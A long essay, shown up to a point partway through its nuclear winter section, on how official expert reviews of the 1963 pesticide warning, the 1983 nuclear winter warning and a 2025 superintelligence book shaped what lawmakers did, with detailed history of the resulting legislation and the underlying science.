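# Official expert reviews of popular risk warnings: when they help lawmakers act and when they hold them back

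## Three official reviews and the warnings they judged

An official expert review is an assessment of a risk by a panel of specialists, commissioned or sponsored by a government or an intergovernmental body. A popular warning is a claim of serious danger made to the general public in a book, article, film or campaign. Governments often want a review after such a warning because voters have heard the claim, officials must answer questions about it, and few lawmakers can judge the science themselves. After the review, lawmakers may hold hearings, pass a law or do nothing, and it is seldom obvious how much the panel's findings influenced their choice.

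The best-known case began with *Silent Spring*, the biologist Rachel Carson's book on the dangers of chemical pesticides. Excerpts ran in the *New Yorker* in June 1962, and the book came out that September (American Heritage, *Rachel Carson and Silent Spring*, 2024). The excerpts disturbed President John F. Kennedy, who asked his Science Advisory Committee to investigate her claims (Environment & Society Portal, *The US Federal Government Responds*). The committee published its report, *Use of Pesticides*, on 15 May 1963.

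In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued in the journal *Science* that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. The US Department of Defense had asked early that year for an assessment of how such a war might affect the atmosphere, and the National Research Council responded with *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985).

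The third warning is about artificial intelligence. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Governments already had a review under way, which grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. According to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, the United Kingdom commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the review, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

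Only the pesticide report began as an answer to the warning it is paired with. The Defense Department made its request months before the *Science* paper appeared, but after Paul Crutzen and John Birks had published an earlier paper. Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* cites that earlier paper as one of the two sources of the nuclear winter idea. The Bletchley governments acted almost two years before Yudkowsky and Soares published. In these two cases nobody asked the experts to rule on a particular paper or book, so any verdict on the warning has to come from comparing the two texts.

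### The two American bodies

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites. He upgraded an existing committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization and moved it to the White House, according to the Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*. Its sixteen members in 1963 were mostly university scientists, and its chairman, Jerome Wiesner, was also Kennedy's special assistant for science and technology. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise the American government, describes the committee's main job as giving the president and the Budget Bureau independent advice, to check agency recommendations that were sometimes self-serving. Several hundred scientists served on its specialized panels.

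The president had good reason to want such a committee's opinion on pesticides, because the agencies that ran the federal spraying programs also made up the board that reviewed them. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

The National Research Council, which still exists, advises the federal government. The National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit corporation chartered by Congress in 1863, set it up for that purpose in 1916. Agencies pay for its studies by contract, as the Defense Nuclear Agency did for the 1985 one, but its committees are not part of those agencies. The 1963 panel worked for one man who could give orders to the departments it criticized, whereas no official was bound to act on the 1985 committee's findings.

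### How a review is made

A review starts with its charge, a written statement of the question the panel must answer and what it must leave out. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2016), lists four stages for a study at the National Academies, as the Academy and its sister bodies now call themselves: setting the charge, choosing the committee, drafting the report and checking the draft. Staff and the sponsor agree on the questions, duration and cost, which the executive committee of the Research Council's governing board must approve. According to the National Academies, the charge sets the limits of the study and determines what expertise the committee needs, so a narrow question tends to produce a panel with a narrow range of expertise.

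The 1985 charge was narrow in this way. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, who had served on Kennedy's committee in 1963, explained in his opening letter that the charge limited the 1985 committee to the atmosphere and excluded "the next logical step," the consequences for life on earth. A legislator therefore could not learn from this committee whether harvests would fail.

The AI report had different limits. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the procedures for the first edition, let Bengio decide the scope but ruled out policy recommendations. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues kept that rule and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. Kennedy's panel had no such rule and proposed amendments to federal law.

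The choice of members matters almost as much. Colin MacLeod, a professor of medicine, chaired the nine-member pesticide panel. It included James Watson, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA the year before, the director of an agricultural experiment station, and a conservation educator from the Massachusetts Audubon Society. Carson was not on it. The Research Council did the opposite in 1985, putting Richard Turco and Brian Toon, two of the five scientists who wrote the *Science* paper, on its committee of eighteen, together with Birks, two retired vice admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Two more of the five, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, appear in the acknowledgments; Sagan appears in neither list. People who have raised an alarm know the evidence best, and including them makes a panel hard to accuse of ignorance, but they are then partly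 judging their own work.

Governments are more directly involved in the AI report. Bengio and colleagues note that twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of its advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts written by a separate team of more than thirty people. Under the 2024 procedures, Bengio appointed the writers and made the final decisions on the text, and nominees who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is listed among the second edition's writers, senior advisers and reviewers.

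Independent experts then review the draft. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the committee does not know who the reviewers are, and neither the sponsor nor the public may have the report until the review is finished. The National Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the text answers the charge without going beyond it, not whether they agree with the findings. Those are today's rules, but the 1985 report carries a notice of the same general kind. Checking that a report stays within its charge protects the committee from the accusation that it has strayed into politics, but it also leaves members little room to answer a better question if they come to think the original was the wrong one.

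The printed pesticide report lists the panel, its four technical assistants and the full committee, but mentions no outside reviewers. Bengio and colleagues had many outside reviewers. Subject specialists read the early drafts, and the government nominees, senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The listed industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which develop the systems being assessed. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate.

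Finally, the way each report was released showed lawmakers whether anyone in power stood behind its findings. Kennedy published the pesticide report under his own signature and said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations and prepare proposals for Congress. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which sponsored the 1985 report, would neither confirm nor deny its data, according to a notice in the front matter. Press called that report an interim statement. British and Indian ministers wrote warm forewords to the 2026 AI report, but it carries a disclaimer separating its content from the views of the governments that supported it. No single official received it as Kennedy had received his panel's report, with departments to instruct and a legislature expecting his proposals.

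### What lawmakers do with a review

Some lawmakers treat a finished review as a reason to hold hearings, since it gives them witnesses to call and questions to ask agencies. Others want political cover. A senator who votes against an industry in her state can tell its managers that the president's scientists left her little choice. A review can also supply wording for a bill. The 1963 panel asked that every pesticide label carry the product's registration number, and a drafter could turn that into law almost unchanged. Lawmakers can use a review as a reason to wait, too, most easily when the experts admit large gaps in knowledge, as Press did in 1985.

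There is little evidence on how often each of these happens, but Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed US congressional committee staff and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. Political advantage can lie in acting or in holding off, so her main finding is consistent with reviews giving lawmakers cover to act and with reviews giving them a reason to delay. Two members of the same committee can even quote the same report for opposite ends. Weiss found little sign that staff used analysis to rethink a problem. If that holds generally, popular warnings are more likely than official reviews to change how people see a danger.

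Staff also valued information more when they knew and trusted its source and understood the source's political motives. This should favor reviews by the National Research Council, which has a long record in Washington, over an international report that governments launched only in 2023.

Legislative outcomes can be set on a scale of four steps, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Hearings, which put a danger on the public record and bind nobody.
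2. Ordered studies, where lawmakers direct an agency to investigate and report back.
3. Rules on procedure or disclosure, which tell people how to carry on an activity or what to reveal about it. Congress took this step in the 1960s when it brought safety into the law on pesticide labels.
4. Restrictions on the activity itself, such as bans, limits and refusals to license.

The scale covers lawmakers' actions, so it leaves out a president's orders to his own agencies, like Kennedy's in 1963. An agency's ban belongs on the fourth step if the agency used powers the legislature gave it, as the EPA did when it stopped licensing DDT in 1972. The steps are rough, because a strict disclosure rule can cost a company more than a ban on a product it hardly sells.

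### Why the comparison is hard

These three pairs of warnings and reviews are a small, non-random sample. *Silent Spring* is famous partly because laws followed it. A scare that a panel reviewed and lawmakers then forgot leaves historians much less evidence, so the well-known cases probably make official reviews look more consequential than they usually are.

The pairs also differ in many ways besides their reviews. Private firms made and sold the pesticides, and Congress could amend a pesticide law it had passed in 1947. The nuclear arsenal belonged to the government whose Defense Department asked for the 1985 assessment. AI developers are mostly private companies in several countries, and the thirty or so governments and organizations behind the AI report share no legislature. If pesticides got stricter laws than nuclear weapons, the review is only one of several possible causes.

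The most serious problem is that no one can know what would have happened without the review. Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution, including pesticide regulation, on 4 April 1963, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary about Carson's book and almost six weeks before Kennedy released his panel's report. The report cannot have caused the hearings, but it may have changed how senators listened once the hearings began, which is much harder to establish. The Royal Society of Canada and an international scientific committee also published assessments of nuclear winter, in 1985 and 1986, so the effect of any one is difficult to isolate. The second AI report is only eight months old, and more assessments are coming soon. According to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, the United Nations has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI that is to publish annual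 reports.

What remains is mostly a matter of dates and words. Dates can rule out a claim of influence, as they do for Ribicoff's announcement, and a phrase that passes from a panel's recommendations into a statute is decent evidence for one. Neither kind of evidence can measure how large the influence was, which leaves room for three views:

- An official review can certify a popular warning, that is, confirm enough of it that lawmakers can cite the experts as grounds for acting.
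- An official review tends to deflate the warning, because the experts' qualifications, or the use officials make of them, take away much of the force that had moved the public.
- Politics decides, and lawmakers respond to disasters, elections and organized interests in much the way they would have done had no panel ever met.

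## The view that an official verdict lets lawmakers act

When a book persuades voters that a product is dangerous, the product's makers can reply that the author has misread the science, and both sides can find experts to support them. Supporters of official review argue that if an official panel agrees with the book, lawmakers don't have to defend it themselves.

The best example for this view is the 1963 pesticide report. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, call it "A Success Story". Their praise carries more weight because they warn that the next four chapters tell more disillusioning stories. *In Sputnik's Shadow* (Wang, 2009), a history of the President's Science Advisory Committee, has a chapter on the committee's response to Carson. Wang suggests that this committee in particular might have listened to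 her because its members shared a "technological skepticism" and were as ready to tell a president what a technology could not do as what it could.

### From the magazine to the Senate

Richard Garwin, a physicist in his first term on the committee, read Carson's excerpts in June 1962. According to Primack and von Hippel, he handed out copies at the next monthly meeting and pressed his colleagues to run their own inquiry, which began several months later.

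At a press conference on 29 August, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he had told the Agriculture Department or the Public Health Service to look more closely at pesticides. Kennedy said that they were already doing so, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (recording at the Environment & Society Portal). A panel of federal officials began the inquiry, which then passed to the Science Advisory Committee, apparently because Kennedy was concerned. This transfer mattered because the law made the Agriculture Department responsible for both promoting farming and regulating pesticides. Its county agents had joined the chemical companies' salesmen in urging farmers to rely on the new synthetic products.

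Carson's opponents already had an official verdict. The National Research Council, which would assess nuclear winter two decades later, had set up committees on pesticides and human health and on pesticides and wildlife. William Darby, who led the first, reviewed *Silent Spring* for the American Chemical Society's news magazine under the title "Silence, Miss Carson". I. L. Baldwin, who led the wildlife committee, reviewed it more politely in *Science* and referred readers to the two committees' reports for a judicial account of the evidence. Primack and von Hippel looked up those reports and thought them brief, superficial and undocumented. Baldwin's committee spent two pages on the wildlife killed by agricultural pest control. It could publish nothing without unanimous approval, and several members had close ties to the Agriculture Department or to pesticide manufacturers. In the autumn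 of 1962, a senator who wanted to do nothing could therefore have cited expert authority for it.

Kennedy's panel met several times over eight months. William Drury, a panel member from the Massachusetts Audubon Society, recalled that the Agriculture Department's people treated pesticides as an all-or-nothing matter and would not discuss the merits of particular products. Company scientists stressed how safe their products were and how much they cost to develop. Carson met with the panel as a consultant for most of a day. Paul Doty, another member, later told Primack and von Hippel that the panel found her much more moderate than the dramatic passages of her book had led them to expect.

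While the panel was still at work, Agriculture Department officials told it that they planned to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with dieldrin, a chemical much more toxic than DDT, to wipe out the white-fringed beetle. The panel's nine members objected vigorously in a private session, but the department was not obliged to listen to them and sprayed on schedule.

When the report came out on 15 May 1963, the CBS documentary had aired and Senator Ribicoff's hearings were already scheduled. Kennedy had often asked how the work was going and urged the panel to hurry. His decision to publish was unusual, because most of the committee's reports dealt with military matters and were still secret when Primack and von Hippel wrote. The Senate hearings opened the next day, a coincidence that the historian Mark Stoll calls serendipitous in the Portal's account. From the first morning, senators could question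 officials about a White House document that the Government Printing Office sold for fifteen cents.

When Carson testified on 4 June, Ribicoff greeted her with "You are the lady who started all this." According to Macmillan's *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*, a textbook chapter, she asked for a commission that would decide pesticide questions in the broad public interest and not for the profit of a few. Congress did not set one up.

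Stoll judges that the report did much to quiet Carson's critics in industry and agriculture. Reviewers of the translations abroad often told their readers that Kennedy's panel had backed her. Primack and von Hippel noticed that the report also moved scientists' argument over the book from denunciation to evidence, though they admit that it would be "grandiloquent" to call the committee a high court of science. Lawmakers could notice that the critics had grown quieter without following the argument over evidence.

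### What the panel wrote

The panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee begins its report with the benefits of pesticides, before discussing harm in detail. It credits pesticides, along with machinery, fertilizer and better crops, with making famine unknown in developed countries. It also credits pesticides with unblemished fruit, cheaper animal protein, and the control of malaria, typhus and yellow fever. In the introduction, the panel states that the country must go on using pesticides to keep these advantages.

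The panel's findings on human health were mostly reassuring, but it worried about effects that nobody had measured. It said DDT had low toxicity to people and other mammals. A small group of volunteers had swallowed up to 35 milligrams a day for months and shown no apparent ill effects over 18 months of observation, although the DDT in their body fat rose to more than twenty times the American average. The panel warned that studies this small could not predict the long-term effects of other compounds, or even of DDT itself. Residues on food in interstate commerce were very low and rarely above the legal limits. Inspection within the states was patchier, and in some of them 3 percent of the fresh fruit and vegetables in wholesale markets carried residues well above the federal limit.

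Other chemicals looked more harmful than DDT. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fed mice dieldrin or its close relative aldrin at ten parts per million, liver tumors became four times as frequent. In one small experiment on pregnant dogs, all 14 puppies whose mothers had eaten dieldrin died while nursing. The panel found almost no other data on how dieldrin affected the unborn.

The strongest findings concern wildlife. Bird deaths approached 80 percent in areas that officials had treated heavily with DDT against Dutch elm disease, with heptachlor against the fire ant, and with aldrin or dieldrin against the Japanese beetle. In both 1954 and 1956, spraying half a pound of DDT an acre against the spruce budworm killed nearly all of that year's young salmon in the Miramichi River in New Brunswick. The panel added that some wildlife died in programs carried out exactly as planned, which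 contradicted the industry's usual defense that pesticides do harm only when careless people misuse them.

The panel also traced how pesticides become more concentrated as they move up the food chain. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a chemical relative of DDT. The plankton contained 5 parts per million, and the fat of the fish contained hundreds to thousands. The grebes that ate the fish died. In Wisconsin and Michigan, earthworms ate fallen elm leaves and stored the DDT from them without being harmed, and robins died from eating the worms.

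The panel found that government officials had good evidence when they judged whether a pesticide killed pests but weaker evidence when they judged whether it was safe. Where there were no data on people, the FDA took the lowest dose that had any effect on the most sensitive test animal and allowed one hundredth of it on food. It had set limits for dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor and chlordane although nobody had established a dose that left the animals unharmed. The agency would not lower a limit unless it believed it could prove in court that the hazard was greater than it had first thought. The federal spraying programs cost about $20 million in 1962 and covered more than 4 million acres. The board that reviewed them had modified many but had never recommended stopping one.

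The recommendations went further than the findings on human health alone supported. The panel wanted a permanent federal mechanism for restricting or refusing pesticides where there was "reasonable doubt" of their safety. It wanted a new panel of toxicologists to review the FDA's limits, starting with those for seven common chemicals. It advised federal agencies to restrict wide use of persistent insecticides, which stay toxic in the environment for years, except against insects that carry disease. It also wrote that "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal," a line campaigners could quote for a decade, but it set no date and proposed no law to achieve this.

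### How much of the book the panel confirmed

A common account of the report goes well beyond its text. All Our Yesterdays' *May 15, 1963* (2025), a page on a history website, repeats G. MacDonald's 1998 statement that the report "confirmed every point highlighted in Silent Spring". MacDonald also gets the report's title wrong. According to the Macmillan textbook, the commission found Carson's claims sound, and Lineberry writes on the History channel's website that it validated her work.

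Those descriptions fit the wildlife evidence, where the panel repeated Carson's accounts of the robins and the grebes in the flat language of a government document. They also fit her attack on the eradication programs, since the panel called the gypsy moth, fire ant, Japanese beetle and white-fringed beetle campaigns failures and recommended control instead of eradication. Carson had also demanded tests of whether pesticides cause cancer, birth defects or harm to later generations, and the panel recommended animal studies over at least two generations in at least two species.

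They do not fit what the panel wrote about people. Carson devoted a chapter of her book to cancer and suspected DDT of causing it. The panel reported that rats fed five parts per million of DDT long term showed liver changes but no evidence of tumors. She had alarmed readers by explaining that DDT returns to them in milk, eggs, meat and fish. The panel agreed that it did, and found it in the body fat of Americans who were not exposed to it at work, but thought that the short food chain leading to human food could be controlled. The panel wanted more research on biological control, which Carson favored, but warned that it had not often succeeded.

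The panel's praise for pesticides was also new. According to the history magazine Distillations, critics had complained that Carson failed to mention larger harvests and the control of malaria, and Monsanto had published an essay imagining a country without pesticides. The panel included the benefits that critics said Carson had left out. Carson had written that she did not want to end all use of insecticides, so her position and the panel's were closer than the tone of the two texts suggests.

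The panel mentions *Silent Spring* once, in the final recommendation, where it remarks that people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until the book was published. Time emphasized this the following week, and thought the report was at least partly designed to encourage laws that would "control, but not prevent" the use of valuable chemicals. If so, the panel's distance from Carson helped. A senator from a farm state could quote a document that began with the harvest, asked for moderate changes and barely mentioned her. The partial endorsement is therefore consistent with the certification view, because the industry could more easily have dismissed a report that agreed with her on everything as a repeat of her book.

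### What Congress passed in 1964

The panel asked for four changes to federal law. A year later Congress made two of them in Public Law 88-305 of 12 May 1964. The act amended the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, under which the Agriculture Department registered pesticides for sale.

| The panel's proposal | Its reason | The 1964 act |
|---|---|---|
| End "protest" registration | A maker could demand registration after the department had refused it | Ended it |
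| Print the registration number on every label | Buyers could not tell an approved product from a refused one | Required it |
| Count fish and wildlife among the useful animals the law protects | Registration mainly protected people and domestic animals | Left it out |
| Put money for studying side effects into the budgets of federal spraying programs | The programs had no funds for field studies | Left it out |

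No pesticide could cross state lines unless the Agriculture Department had registered it. Under protest registration, if the department refused, the maker could insist in writing, and the department then had to register the product and note its own protest. The label did not mention the dispute. To get the product off the market, the government had to go to court and prove its case while shops went on selling it.

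The 1964 act made refusals of registration binding. A maker who disagreed could ask for a public hearing or a committee of experts selected by the National Academy of Sciences, much as the panel had suggested when it wrote that industry still needed some protection from arbitrary decisions. The act also let the Secretary of Agriculture cancel an existing registration through the same procedure, and suspend one immediately to prevent an imminent hazard to the public. These powers went beyond the panel's four proposals.

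This law was at step three on the four-step scale of outcomes. It banned no chemical and did not limit how much anyone could spray. It also left out wildlife, which looks like a serious omission given the panel's pages on birds and salmon. However, the 1947 law already treated a product as misbranded if it injured vertebrate animals when people used it as directed, which may be why the panel asked Congress only to "clarify" its intent.

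The report itself poses a bigger problem for the certification view. The panel noted that the Agriculture Department had already recommended putting registration numbers on labels, and that the department also thought protest registration evaded the intent of the law. Congress thus passed the two changes that the regulating department already wanted, so the panel cannot have given lawmakers the idea. The panel may still have influenced Congress, since the department's wishes had not become law before the report, Kennedy had asked for legislative proposals by the day he released it, and Congress acted within twelve months. But that timing also fits a Congress reacting to the book and the television broadcast.

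### From the 1964 law to the DDT ban

Anyone who credits the 1963 report has to explain why DDT stayed on sale for another eight years. The panel had called for the elimination of persistent toxic pesticides, but Congress passed a law on registration procedure and left its enforcement to the department that had sprayed Norfolk. Historians also tend to credit others for the eventual ban. Davis, in *Banned*, describes the end of DDT as the culmination of a decade of activism that followed Carson's book. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, calls Carson the godmother of the ban, of Earth Day and of the Environmental Protection Agency.

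Much of what happened in between had nothing to do with Kennedy's panel. The Science Advisory Committee returned to pollution in 1965 with *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, and Primack and von Hippel credit the two reports together with starting to turn federal policy away from mass eradication campaigns. The evidence against DDT grew stronger as researchers found that it made birds lay eggs with thin shells, which broke during incubation. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, a recent scientific review, counts this among the severe effects that led to the bans, but the 1963 report contains nothing about eggshells. Oil spilled off Santa Barbara and the Cuyahoga River caught fire in 1969, and the first Earth Day followed in April 1970.

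In 1969 Robert Finch, Nixon's Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, appointed a second panel, a commission on pesticides and health led by Emil Mrak, a food scientist and former chancellor of the University of California at Davis. That December, the Mrak Commission recommended that the government end all uses of DDT and DDD (another name for the Clear Lake chemical) within two years, except those essential to human health or welfare. The 1963 panel had stated a goal but set no date. Supporters of certification can fairly cite the Mrak report as further evidence for their view. Their opponents can ask why the government needed another verdict if the one from 1963 was enough.

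In the autumn of 1969, before the two years had run out, the Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers, petitioned the Agriculture Department to cancel the registration of DDT. The department acted against only a few uses, such as spraying shade trees and tobacco, so the group went to court. By the time the judges ruled in January 1971, Nixon had created the Environmental Protection Agency and moved pesticide registration into it, so the case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, is named after the agency's first head.

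The ruling supports the best reply to the objection. The federal appeals court in Washington held that any substantial question about a pesticide's safety required the government to begin cancelling its registration. The judges based this on the 1964 amendment, which abolished protest registration, the rule that had let a company keep selling a pesticide while the government tried to prove harm. They concluded that Congress had done this to shift the burden of proof, so that once the government raised a serious doubt, the manufacturer had to show that the product was safe.

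The panel had made a similar complaint in 1963. It had objected to protest registration, reported that the FDA would not tighten a limit without a case it could win in court, and asked for restrictions on the basis of "reasonable doubt". Congress did not adopt that phrase, but it did adopt a procedure in which doubt had consequences, and a court later interpreted the procedure nearly as the panel had wanted. Lawmakers have set different standards of evidence for other dangers.

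After the agency issued its cancellation notices, the makers of DDT products used their right to a hearing, which took seven months. The examiner concluded that DDT should stay on the market. William Ruckelshaus overruled him in June 1972 and cancelled almost all the remaining uses in the United States, except for public health. Congress did not rewrite the pesticide law until that October, so the order against DDT rested on the 1947 act as amended in 1964. The narrow law therefore mattered more than its contents suggest.

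The burden-of-proof argument still has a weak point. For five years, the officials who held the 1964 law's new powers left DDT on the market, and no one used those powers against it until there had been a lawsuit, a new agency and better evidence about birds. Primack and von Hippel, who admire the 1963 report, also write that another decade of effort by groups like the Environmental Defense Fund was necessary before the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides declined. They credit the report with giving the president advice that the Agriculture Department was not giving him, drawing scientists into the problem and lowering resistance inside the government to further steps. They also believe that without *Silent Spring* the government would probably have gone on relying on the committees that Baldwin and Darby led.

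## The view that an official review weakens a warning

In 1962 the chemical industry's allies could quote two National Research Council committees against Rachel Carson. People who think official reviews weaken warnings consider this typical. An author who wants to alarm the public describes one terrible outcome, and readers remember it. Experts then check the claim, list its assumptions, put a range on each one and ask for more research. Even if they are right on every point, a government that would rather not change its policy can quote these respected scientists on how little anyone knows.

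Some warnings exaggerate, and a review should weaken those. Critics of official reviews therefore need a case in which a warning lost more force than the evidence justified, and they have to say whether the panel or the officials who quoted it were responsible. Nuclear winter is a good test case because the warning, the review, the Pentagon's reply and decades of later research are all public.

### A whole hemisphere in one column of air

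The idea began when *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about what a nuclear war might do to the ozone layer. He and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, also considered fires, and speculated that a million square kilometers of forest might burn. They thought the smoke could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks, but they did not calculate how cold it would get.

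The public heard about five scientists' nuclear winter results before most scientists could read the paper. At the end of October 1983, Sagan (1983) described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He explained that his colleagues had tested their methods on volcanoes, whose dust cools the earth by a fraction of a degree, and that their results matched the measurements well. Scores of newspaper reports, magazine articles and television segments followed, according to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

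Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues (1983) published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science* that December. They simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT). In many of these simulations, smoke and dust circled the earth within one to two weeks, average light fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. They also calculated that about 100 megatons over major cities, less than 1 percent of what the United States and the Soviet Union owned, could keep the land below freezing for months.

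The 100-megaton threshold mattered most for policy. Sagan (1983), writing for policymakers in *Foreign Affairs*, argued for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. If the threshold was wrong, his argument for such deep cuts lost its main support.

The model behind these numbers was one-dimensional. It represented the atmosphere of the whole hemisphere as a single column of air that varied only with height. The authors chose a war scenario, estimated the smoke and dust it would produce, spread them evenly through the column, and calculated how much sunlight would reach the ground and how much the ground would cool. They treated land and ocean separately and used the average sunlight for the year, so the model did not include coasts or seasons.

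Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, gave a fair account of what this left out in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). He pointed out that oceans cover almost three-fourths of the planet and hold enormous amounts of heat, which would moderate the cold, especially near coasts. Real smoke would start in separate places and take a week or more to spread, so the average temperature would drop more slowly than in the model. The model also removed smoke from the air at the normal rate, but heavy smoke would change the weather that washes it out, and nobody knew whether this would speed up or slow down removal. The 1983 paper had already acknowledged the point about oceans. It called its results "necessarily imprecise" but described serious effects as the most probable.

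### What the committee found

The National Research Council released its assessment on 11 December 1984, though its title page is dated 1985. The Pentagon-funded committee, which included Toon and Turco, started from the one-dimensional analysis and reviewed almost all the related work then under way.

The committee's baseline scenario was a war in which the two sides explode 6,500 megatons, about half of the world's arsenal, all between 30 and 70 degrees north. They detonate 1,500 megatons at ground level, which throws up dust, and 5,000 in the air, which starts fires. They aim 1,500 of those 5,000 at military, economic and political targets that happen to lie in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. Where possible, the committee took each physical value from the middle of its plausible range.

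To estimate the smoke from cities, the committee assumed that three-quarters of the burnable material in the affected areas would burn, that 4 percent of what burned would become smoke, and that water condensing in the rising plume would remove half of the smoke early on. On these assumptions, for every 1,000 tons of burnable material, 750 tons burn, 30 tons become smoke and 15 tons stay in the air.

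Each of these figures could be wrong. According to the committee's summary, limited data put the share that becomes smoke anywhere from 1 to 6 percent. The 1983 paper assumed early removal of 25 to 50 percent, which the same team revised to 10 to 25 percent in 1990. The table follows 1,000 tons of burnable material through the committee's baseline and two other combinations of these values.

| | Low case | Committee's baseline | High case |
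|---|---|---|---|
| Burned | 750 tons | 750 tons | 750 tons |
| Share that becomes smoke | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Smoke produced | 7.5 tons | 30 tons | 45 tons |
| Share removed early | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Smoke left in the air | 3.75 tons | 15 tons | 40.5 tons |

The high case leaves almost eleven times as much smoke as the low case, although only two of the factors changed. If the amount of burnable material in cities is also uncertain by a factor of two, which is reasonable given how far later estimates moved, the ratio grows to almost twenty-two.

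That figure exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three factors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the errors are independent and each range covers the same share of the possibilities, the usual method is to add the squares of the logarithms and take the square root: √((ln 6)² + (ln 1.8)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.0. The combined range is then a factor of about e^2.0, or roughly seven and a half. That is still wide, mostly because of uncertainty about the share of fuel that turns to smoke.

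The effect on sunlight is even more sensitive, because light passing through an absorbing layer falls off exponentially with the amount of absorber. The committee estimated that its average smoke load could at first cut the light underneath by a factor of 100. If 1 percent of the fuel turned into smoke instead of 4 percent, the factor would be the fourth root of 100, or about 3. At 6 percent, it would be 1,000. Smoke also scatters some light downward, so this rule overstates the differences, but the plausible range still runs from a dim day to almost complete darkness.

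The committee nevertheless gave a temperature estimate. Simulations with three-dimensional models suggested that a baseline war in summer might cool the interiors of the northern continents by 10 to 25°C, with smaller drops along the coasts. A place that normally averages 20°C in July would average between −5 and 10°C. The same war in winter might hardly change temperatures in the northern temperate zone, though places farther south would still cool significantly. The committee said it could not estimate the most probable temperature change, and that a single number would not describe the situation. On this point the official text is weaker than the 1983 paper, which did state what was most probable.

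The committee's main conclusion is much closer to the paper. It found a "clear possibility" that a major nuclear war would severely affect great portions of the land in the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the effects lay near the mild end of its range or the committee had overlooked something that would reduce the damage. It recommended including these effects in any analysis of the consequences of nuclear war. It also wrote that any war in which cities were attacked could produce nearly as much smoke as the baseline, even if the attackers used a very small fraction of the existing arsenals. That comes close to supporting the claim about 100 megatons, though the committee gave no number.

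Some readers of the drafts thought even this went too far. They told the committee that the only scientifically valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The committee disagreed because it thought that, given the human stakes, waiting for a strong scientific case might be unwise. It also worried that people would misread a report without conclusions as a refutation of the whole idea. It had foreseen the main danger that the deflation view describes and tried to write its report to prevent it.

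Another reader thought the committee had played down how little anyone knew about smoke from burning forests and cities. In *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo to colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory that also went to the physicist Edward Teller, Knox (1984) wrote that the report "could have been better" but that he was relieved it was as good as it was. Because a scientist at a weapons laboratory found the report too confident, it is hard to argue that the committee had watered down the warning to please the Pentagon.

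The committee's instructions excluded effects on life, which weakened the warning more than anything the committee wrote. The committee could say only that the effect on survivors could be severe and that others should study it. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, also studied agriculture, and it chose a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case analyses. It finished in September 1985 and concluded that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war could do more damage worldwide than the explosions themselves, but the Pentagon had already answered Congress by then.

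### What the Pentagon did with it

Congress asked for that answer in 1984, before the committee had published anything. Section 1107 of the Defense Department's authorization act for 1985 required the Secretary of Defense to send an unclassified report to the armed services committees of both houses by 1 March 1985. He had to review the science, including the biological consequences, and evaluate what it implied for nuclear strategy, targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defense. He also had to explain how he would use the results in policy and describe Soviet research on the subject. The 1983 warning was therefore enough to get Congress to order a study, the second step on the four-step scale of legislative outcomes, without an official verdict.

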